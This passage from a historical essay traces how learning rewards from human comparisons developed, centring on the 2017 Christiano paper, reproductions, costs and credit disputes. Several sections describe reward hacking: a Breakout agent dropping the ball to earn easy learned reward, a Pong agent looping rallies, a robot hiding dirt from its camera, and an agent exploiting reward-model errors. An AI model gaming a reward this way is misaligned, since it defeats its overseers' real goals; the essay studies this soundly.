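Deep TAMER is fast because it skips most of the trial and error. The network predicts how a person would rate each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The system credits each rating to actions from the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds. This suits Bowling, where the pins fall a few seconds after the throw, but it would work less well in a game where consequences take much longer to appear. The part of the network that processes images was also pretrained on screens from random play, so it did not have to learn to process images during the 15 minutes.

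Warnell and colleagues pointed out that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs a simulator and millions of steps of experience while people give feedback. Their own method needed only a few thousand steps and ran on ordinary computers. They also had better evidence about differences between trainers, because nine people repeated the same experiment. However, they tested only one game.

| Work | Who trained the agents | Feedback | What the agent perceived | Human time per behaviour |
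|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilarski and colleagues, 2011 | A user of the system | Approval or disapproval | Joint angles and muscle signals | Under 10 minutes |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, January 2017 | One of the authors | Scores of +1, +4 or −1 | Hand-built features of camera images | Under 2 minutes |
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Contractors, and the authors on some tasks | Comparisons of clips | Robot measurements or game images | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
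| Warnell and colleagues, September 2017 | Nine trainers | Positive and negative ratings | Game images | 15 minutes |

Before 2017, TAMER had already relied on non-experts for training, and the e-puck experiments had trained a robot from real people's comparisons on a small scale. Among these works, Christiano and colleagues were the first to train deep networks on comparisons from people outside the research team. They did so on 13 benchmark tasks, far more than any of the others covered.

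### When people disagree with the score

Contractors did less well in the follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They again had no experience of reinforcement learning and judged clips of the same length, but the agents now also learned from an expert's demonstrations. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, did about as well in most of the nine games, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. As in 2017, only one run with human labels was available to examine in detail.

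Simple mistakes explain only part of the difference. Ibarz and colleagues found that people gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, while the 2017 correction for random answers allows for about 5%. When the researchers added mistakes to synthetic labels at these rates, performance fell only a little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

In the other two games, people wanted something different from what the score measured. In Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the agent could sometimes gain learned reward by letting the ball drop and then making an easy hit after the restart. The 2017 guide to Breakout lists "hit the ball with the paddle" before breaking the blocks. If the contractors in 2018 worked from similar wording, the instructions may have contributed to the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which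 the player died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive.

Rewarding steps towards the goal had helped in Enduro. The difference may be that a car soon passes the one in front if it keeps gaining on it, but a Breakout agent can miss the ball and hit it again many times without ever clearing the wall.

The 2018 results also help explain the trouble with Qbert. Over clips of 25 steps, the reward model trained on human answers missed small differences, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, while the model trained on synthetic labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both models agreed well with the game score, so people had conveyed the right goal even though their answers were too coarse to distinguish similar clips.

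### Simulated raters in recent research

Many researchers still use a program in place of people. *SENIOR* (2025) tests a method for simulated robot arms with a scripted teacher to make evaluation quick. The teacher always prefers the clip with more true reward, and the paper describes this setup as an upper limit on performance. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different preferences, then alters 16% or 28% of their labels to imitate human error. These rates are well above the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed. But the most damaging human answers in 2018 were consistent, and altered labels poorly imitate a habit that most raters share, such as valuing hits over points.

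Some recent studies compare real and simulated raters. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents from recorded behaviour on seven datasets. Four people from outside robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks, and the human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier study. The average score was 78.6 with a scripted rater and 75.5 with people. Most of the difference came from a walking robot. On one of its two datasets, it scored 108.1 with the scripted rater and 90.8 with people. The hopping robot scored slightly higher with people. Two of the robot-arm tasks have the same scores and spreads with the scripted rater, possibly because of a copying error, so the averages may be slightly off.

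*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap when eight people rated whole trajectories. The paper still warns against relying on simulated feedback alone. Participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards, which a simulated rater would not do.

Comparisons of this kind favour the simulated rater, because researchers judge the finished agent by the same true reward that produced the synthetic labels. An agent that learns a different human preference therefore counts as a failure. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study in which most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward in some comparisons, because a robot can earn a lot of reward while moving in a clumsy or indirect way. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward and were encouraged to use it when unsure, so their other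 answers may have followed the true reward more closely than they would have otherwise.

Human raters are sometimes experts. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recruited ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with a tool for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the two methods were equally good, the group tool would win at least seven sessions by chance about 17% of the time, and the study does not claim statistical significance.

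The participants in *CRED* (2026) were closer to the 2017 idea of a non-expert. Twenty-five people from a university campus each answered six questions per task about a robot that handled objects on a table or navigated. The choice of questions matters a great deal with so few answers, and in most comparisons CRED's questions led to a significantly more accurate reward than those of two other methods. Testing this many people also shows how results vary from person to person, which a single run with pooled labels cannot show.

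*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses the inconsistency between contractors that Christiano and colleagues suspected. Fifty people scored agents in real time on Atari Bowling and two other tasks, and the system converted their scores into preferences. When the feedback was good, learning from one person's preferences beat an earlier method based on scores. The researchers tested this by separately analyzing the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. Combining the raters' reward models by vote worked best both for these 15 and for all 50, and it beat expert-designed rewards on the more complex tasks. Christiano and colleagues had instead pooled all the contractors' answers into one dataset.

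## Was the advance conceptual or a matter of engineering?

The NIPS conference accepted the paper by Christiano and colleagues and published three anonymous reviews alongside it. Reviewer 2 wrote that it "implements previously existing systems" in much higher-dimensional problems, and called the method a trivial extension that posed no major difficulties. Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting and technically sound, but "rather incremental" and too close to earlier preference-based reinforcement learning, such as the 2016 method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann. Reviewer 1 noted that it offered little theory and no guarantees, but recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted. Reviewer 1 also correctly predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community".

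Christiano and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They said their basic approach came from earlier work and claimed to offer the first evidence that it could scale economically. Reviewers 2 and 3 mostly judged the method, the part for which the authors claimed the least, while Reviewer 1 gave more weight to the evidence.

Using a deep network for the reward was a bigger change in 2017 than using a neural network for the policy. The Paris group's robots had already used neural networks as policies in 2011, with 121 weights. So Reviewer 3 also misidentified the novelty when objecting that the main algorithmic contribution might be "just using a NN to approximate the policy" (NN means neural network).

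### How old were the ideas?

Christiano and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website, but not in the preprint's, that their "approach separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it." This is the best starting point for arguing that the advance was conceptual, because the separation has practical benefits. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and evaluate it on its own. The agent can also practise on behaviour that nobody has judged.

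But researchers already had a name for methods of this kind. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, sort algorithms by what they learn from comparisons:

- a policy, learned directly from the comparisons
- a preference model, which predicts which of two options the expert would choose
- a utility function, which gives each option a score of its own

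Given a preference model or a utility function, a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm can often learn the policy. The 2017 method learns a utility function, as *Programming by Feedback* did in 2014 and the Darmstadt method did in 2016. The survey was submitted in December 2016, six months before the preprint, and revised in November 2017. The 2017 method did not require a new category in it.

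Researchers outside preference learning had also separated learning a goal from learning how to achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, produces a reward that an agent can then learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Christiano with introducing a related idea in 2016, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives feedback on only part of its experience.

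Christiano and colleagues named a framework that already covered their method. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, a human and a robot play a game together to maximise the human's reward. The 2017 method could be seen as a special case in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

#### Judging without demonstrating

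The 2017 authors wanted people to be able to teach behaviour they could recognise but not perform. The Paris group had started from the same problem in 2011, with robot swarms in which nobody could demonstrate what each robot should do. Wirth and colleagues write that the whole field aims to make reinforcement learning usable by non-experts and for more tasks.

Outside reinforcement learning, people had also guided programs by choosing among their results. The 2017 paper cites Picbreeder, a 2008 system that let people evolve pictures together online, and a 2016 study in which people bred behaviours for the video game character Super Mario. Users of such systems need to know what they like, but not how to produce it.

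The idea of replacing absolute values with relative ones had guided preference-based reinforcement learning since 2011, and Wirth and colleagues call it the key idea of the whole field. This history can get lost, as when *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training with unverified rewards, describes Christiano as having pioneered RLHF and says the "key insight" was that people are better at comparing two options than at giving absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues did report that comparisons were easier for people in some domains.

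#### Rewards without features

The case for a conceptual advance is strongest on features, the measurements that a designer or an algorithm uses to summarise behaviour. Wirth and colleagues list eight earlier papers whose methods need each trajectory to be described by features. These include the 2012 clip method from Oregon State, the 2016 Darmstadt method and the Paris group's first two papers. The 2017 Atari reward model learned its own features from the pixels.

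Using a deep network saved the designer some work and also widened the range of preferences that could be learned. A method that scores a robot by the time it spends in each of nine situations can learn only preferences about those situations, however many comparisons a person makes. A deep network can in principle represent almost any preference about what is on the screen, though it may need many more comparisons to learn one.

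Still, inverse reinforcement learning had used neural-network rewards by 2015, and the comparison loss was nearly the same as one that search engines had used since 2005. Christiano and colleagues applied a known kind of model in a field that had not tried it on images. By the standards set out at the start, this is a new combination, closer to algorithmic or engineering novelty than to a new idea of what to learn.

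### How trivial was the extension?

The time needed to reproduce the 2017 method suggests that building it was not trivial, even for a competent programmer with the paper in hand. Matthew Rahtz reproduced it as a side project and wrote about the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). It took him eight months, although he had expected three and meant that estimate to be pessimistic.

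Getting the code to work on a test problem that was meant to be simple, moving a dot to the centre of a square, took Rahtz four times as long as writing the first implementation. Some of the delay came from other commitments, but Rahtz also got stuck on bugs that gave almost no sign of where they were.

The worst bug took a couple of months to find. The system uses the agent's observations to train both the policy and the reward model, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them (put the pixel values on a standard scale) for the reward model. The reward model still predicted preferences accurately, so nothing seemed wrong with it, but the agent didn't learn. Rahtz noticed that training went much better when the network received the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. Taking the difference sets the unchanging background to zero, and from this clue Rahtz eventually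 found the missing normalisation.

Another bug involved dropout. The reward model processes the two clips of a pair with two copies of the same network. In Rahtz's implementation, dropout switched off different units in each copy, so the copies treated the clips differently. When Rahtz fixed this, training broke down completely, even though the reward model's accuracy looked exactly the same.

In both cases, a reward model that scored well on its own metric either did not produce a good agent or did so for reasons its builder did not understand. Earlier methods that used only a few features were much less prone to this problem, because a person could read the learned weights.

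Even the working system was unreliable. When Rahtz reran the dot experiment three times with settings that had worked before, only one run succeeded. Repeating every experiment with several random seeds made the project more expensive. The whole project used 442 hours on GPU machines and thousands of hours on CPUs, and cost about $850.

#### What the working version left out

The version that finally worked was simpler than the original. Rahtz's published code uses no ensemble, chooses clips at random, and requests preferences at a constant rate. It also omits the correction for random answers and needs only one of the original's three guards against overfitting, dropout. With this version, one agent learned Pong from synthetic labels, and another learned from human answers to stay level with other cars in Enduro.

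Rahtz's reproduction weakens the case that the novelty lay in the paper's list of modifications. Most of them turned out to be unnecessary for the tasks he tried, while normalising the rewards, which Christiano and colleagues describe as a typical preprocessing step, held him up for months. However, he reproduced only a small part of the original results, with one of the seven benchmark games and none of the simulated robots. He also kept the weather constant in Enduro, because changes in the background had confused the original agent. The modifications he left out may matter more on other tasks.

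Rahtz's experience is good evidence that the extension was not trivial for a newcomer, but weaker evidence about the original team, whose members had more experience and better tools. Christiano has recalled that the project began after he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. If so, the team produced a preprint with 15 benchmark tasks in less than six months. Many of Rahtz's problems, such as runs that fail for no visible reason, would have come up in any deep reinforcement learning project at the time.

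Rahtz's conclusions support the view that the advance was a matter of engineering. He thought his engineering had improved a lot, including his understanding of asynchronous design, but that his research ability had not. He advised others to avoid papers that "require multiple parts working together in coordination". Reviewer 2 may have been right that the combination was an obvious idea, but readers of the finished paper could not see how easily it failed.

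### Would a learned reward survive being optimised?

Errors matter more in a reward model than in most neural networks, because the agent looks for behaviour that the model rates highly, including behaviour that it rates highly by mistake. Suppose the true reward is always between 0 and 1. The reward model is exactly right in 999 situations out of 1,000, but gives a reward of 10 in the last one, where the true reward is 0. Its average error is only 0.01, but an agent that finds the faulty situation and stays there will receive at least ten times as much learned reward as it could anywhere else, and no true reward.

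Before 2017, it was unclear how serious this problem would be for a deep network trained on a few thousand human answers. Some earlier results were encouraging. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had trained robots on neural-network rewards, and in 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had trained policies on a signal that kept changing during training. But these methods learned from demonstrations, which gave the system examples of good behaviour from the start. In the 2017 experiments, the first clips came from an agent acting at random, and the system had no demonstrations to learn from.

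The ablations showed that the method could have failed. Agents learned most of the tasks when people kept answering questions throughout training. When the questions stopped early in training, the learned reward failed, and the Pong agent settled into endless rallies. This was new information about deep reward models, and nobody could have predicted it from the results on small problems, where a linear reward left the agent less room to exploit errors.

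Christiano has given a different account of what people doubted. He recalled in 2023 that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many who worked on alignment, thought it was impractical to train AI systems with expensive human evaluations. The paper's use of "economically" in its claim directly addresses this concern about cost. Christiano had considered using only synthetic feedback in a version of the project, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. Christiano called the first project surprisingly successful.

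These recollections fit the evidential case well, since they describe a demonstration meant to change people's minds. But Christiano wrote them years later to defend his decision to work on RLHF, and there is no survey of what researchers believed in 2016. Reviewer 2 saw no major difficulties in the extension, which suggests that not everyone shared the doubts, although the reviewer had already seen the results.

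### What "scale" meant

An Atari run in 2017 needed one graphics card, an Nvidia K80, for about a day, rather than the large clusters of computers that scaling an AI method usually suggests in 2026. The $25 estimate came from this, and Rahtz's figures confirm it. In 2018, a machine with the same card cost $0.85 an hour from Google or $1.20 from a more convenient service, or $20 to $29 a day.

The whole set of Atari experiments was also affordable. For each of the seven games, the paper describes one run with human answers, three runs at each of three numbers of synthetic labels, and three runs with the true reward, or 13 in all. The ablations add five conditions with three runs each. This makes

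7 × (13 + 15) = 196 runs,

which would cost about $4,900 at $25 each. The real bill must have been higher, because this leaves out failed runs, early experiments and the contractors' pay. But a university group could have paid for it.

The tasks became harder and the networks larger. According to Christiano and colleagues, the Paris group had worked on small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, while their own simulated robots had dozens. The Atari reward model had at least 60,000 weights, compared with nine for the pole-balancing task in *Programming by Feedback*. These are large steps for the field, but the claim to have reached "state-of-the-art" systems refers to the algorithms and benchmarks of the time, not the amount of computing.

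The low cost makes it harder to attribute the advance to OpenAI's and DeepMind's resources. Money probably mattered less than tools and skills, and most of the tools were new. TRPO dates from 2015. A3C, whose synchronous form trained the Atari agents, dates from 2016, as does OpenAI Gym, which connected the agents to the games and robots. The paper that introduced TensorFlow, the software used for the neural networks, also appeared in 2016. An academic group could hardly have started the same experiment much before then, and would have had to learn deep reinforcement learning first.

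### Was someone else about to do it?

A month after the preprint, another group published a method for learning rewards from comparisons. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) addressed much the same problem. People have trouble demonstrating aggressive driving or steering a robot arm with many joints, and even more trouble assigning a number to each action. With this method, they compare two trajectories instead. The researchers tested it on simulated driving and then in a study with real people.

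Their way of choosing questions was more ambitious than that of Christiano and colleagues. The system constructed new trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car, rather than picking pairs from behaviour the agent had already produced. It searched for the question that would remove the most volume from the set of reward functions that could still be right.

An idealised example shows what this means. Suppose all the remaining reward functions are equally plausible and people never make mistakes. If half of them predict each answer, the answer removes 50%, and ten such questions leave about 0.1% of the original set. If 95% of them predict one answer, that answer will probably come and remove only 5%. On average, this question removes

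0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.5%.

Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on how many rounds their method needs to converge, while the 2017 paper has no comparable result.

However, three years later Sadigh and others were still working on rewards with a less rigid structure, and their work was not moving towards Atari games. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, instead of a deep network.

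The Darmstadt researchers were closer in method. Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), addressed the same general problem. Wirth submitted it on 27 April 2017 and defended it on 21 June, nine days after DeepMind announced its results. Other researchers were training deep networks with human feedback other than comparisons. *Deep TAMER* appeared in September, and a 2017 study by Lin and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning with human feedback to three-dimensional environments and tried to handle poor or intermittent feedback.

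By 2017, different groups had collected comparisons from real people, optimized learned rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning, and used human feedback with deep networks, but none of these works combined all three. Christiano and colleagues placed their paper in a "recent trend" of scaling reward learning to deep networks. It seems likely that someone else would have made the combination within a few years, though a different team might have used only synthetic labels.

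Christiano agreed in 2023, writing that people were definitely going to develop RLHF sooner or later and that the benefit of doing it early was to get started on the problems that come after it. He had an interest in this view, because critics accused him of speeding up dangerous AI development, and the work did less harm if it would have happened anyway. One critic replied that apart from Anthropic, some of whose staff came from OpenAI, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT appeared. That exchange was about language models, where the work took much longer than the Atari experiments.

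### Who gets the credit?

Later accounts differ partly because their authors come from different parts of this history. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, who developed the 2016 method, wrote the preference-learning survey with Akrour, the first author of the Paris group's papers. They describe a field with many algorithms but no coherent framework, in which non-expert users and learned utilities are familiar topics. They also knew the safety research behind the 2017 paper, since they cite a 2016 paper on AI safety by Amodei, Christiano and others for their example of reward hacking, in which a cleaning robot covers up dirt so that its camera cannot see it.

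Kaufmann and colleagues call their survey the continuation of that one. One of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, had helped to develop preference-based reinforcement learning. He published a framework for it in 2012 with Cheng and Fürnkranz, whose 2011 paper the survey names as one of the two origins of RLHF. The survey's history was therefore written partly by a participant, though this does not make it wrong.

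Kaufmann and colleagues also say that Christiano and colleagues used the older term, "preference-based reinforcement learning", yet other researchers often cite them as the founding reference for RLHF. Many people now associate RLHF with reward models and deep reinforcement learning, and the older term with learning a policy directly. By that usage, the 2017 paper comes close to being the first RLHF paper by definition, however much its ideas draw on earlier work.

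The scope of the survey has a similar effect. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on methods in which

- a reward model is the only source of information about the goal,
- people give feedback while the agent is learning, and
- the agent does not have to wait for them.

This almost describes the 2017 method. The later survey treats the last condition as key to making such methods practical, and it focuses on work after 2017 because the earlier survey covers what came before.

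Kaufmann and colleagues disagree with Akrour about what came before. In their view, the earlier survey mainly covered methods that learn policies without a reward model, and reward modelling became dominant only afterwards. Akrour, who helped write that survey, cites it in his 2024 talk as evidence that the most common route was already from preferences to rewards to reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the field's standard approach in 2017 if Akrour is right, but helped make a less common approach standard if Kaufmann and colleagues are right. In either case the approach was not marginal, since the survey includes learning a utility function as one of three established approaches.

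#### Concessions

Akrour calls the 2017 work "one of the first" deep implementations of preference-based reinforcement learning and notes its large study with non-expert users. But Akrour describes "concessions" that made it possible to use deep networks, while the 2017 authors describe modifications that helped. The system takes its questions from stored behaviour instead of generating behaviour that would make the questions more informative. It estimates uncertainty with only three networks and selects the pairs they disagree on most. Akrour suspects that this selection method leads to too much exploration, because the reward model doesn't need to be equally accurate everywhere.

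From this point of view, the method lost a feature of APRIL (2012), which searched for a new policy before every question to make the answer as useful as possible. With deep reinforcement learning, each such search is a long training run. If each of the 5,500 Atari questions had required a new one-day run, asking them all would have taken 15 years. Giving up the search was therefore sensible, but Akrour is right that it made the questions less informative. Akrour is wrong, however, to say in the slides that the three networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons.

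#### A history that leads to ChatGPT

Lambert earned a doctorate in robotics, built an RLHF team shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and has trained many language models with the method. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, the history chapter still calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference" and the work that introduced RLHF. The chapter discusses TAMER and COACH as related early methods, then moves to 2017 without describing the Paris, Oregon or Darmstadt methods.

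Lambert's chapter, "A Tiny History of RLHF", deliberately concentrates on the work that led to ChatGPT and refers readers to surveys for the rest. 2017 is a reasonable place to start such a history, because the researchers who brought RLHF to language models at OpenAI included Christiano and built on this project. But a paper can start a line of work without originating its ideas, and the word "introducing" doesn't distinguish between the two.

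#### The authors looking back

In his retrospective, Christiano describes training an AI system towards actions that people rate highly as the simplest plausible strategy for alignment, and one likely to run into serious difficulties. He does not claim to have invented it. He wanted to build it so that researchers could move on to techniques for tasks that people cannot easily judge, because those techniques need the same ingredients. He also argues that turning a theoretical idea into a working system builds expertise that theory alone does not. The benefits he lists mostly concern engineering and evidence.

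The 2018 follow-up on Atari, which Leike co-authored, lists about ten earlier works on human ratings and rankings, including Akrour's 2012 paper and the 2016 Darmstadt method, before naming the 2017 paper as its direct predecessor. Also in 2018, Leike and others proposed reward modelling as a general approach to alignment. Lambert treats this as a turning point, when reward models became more than a tool for solving reinforcement learning problems. That broader idea has a better claim to conceptual novelty than the 2017 algorithm, but it came a year later and drew on the success of the Atari experiments.
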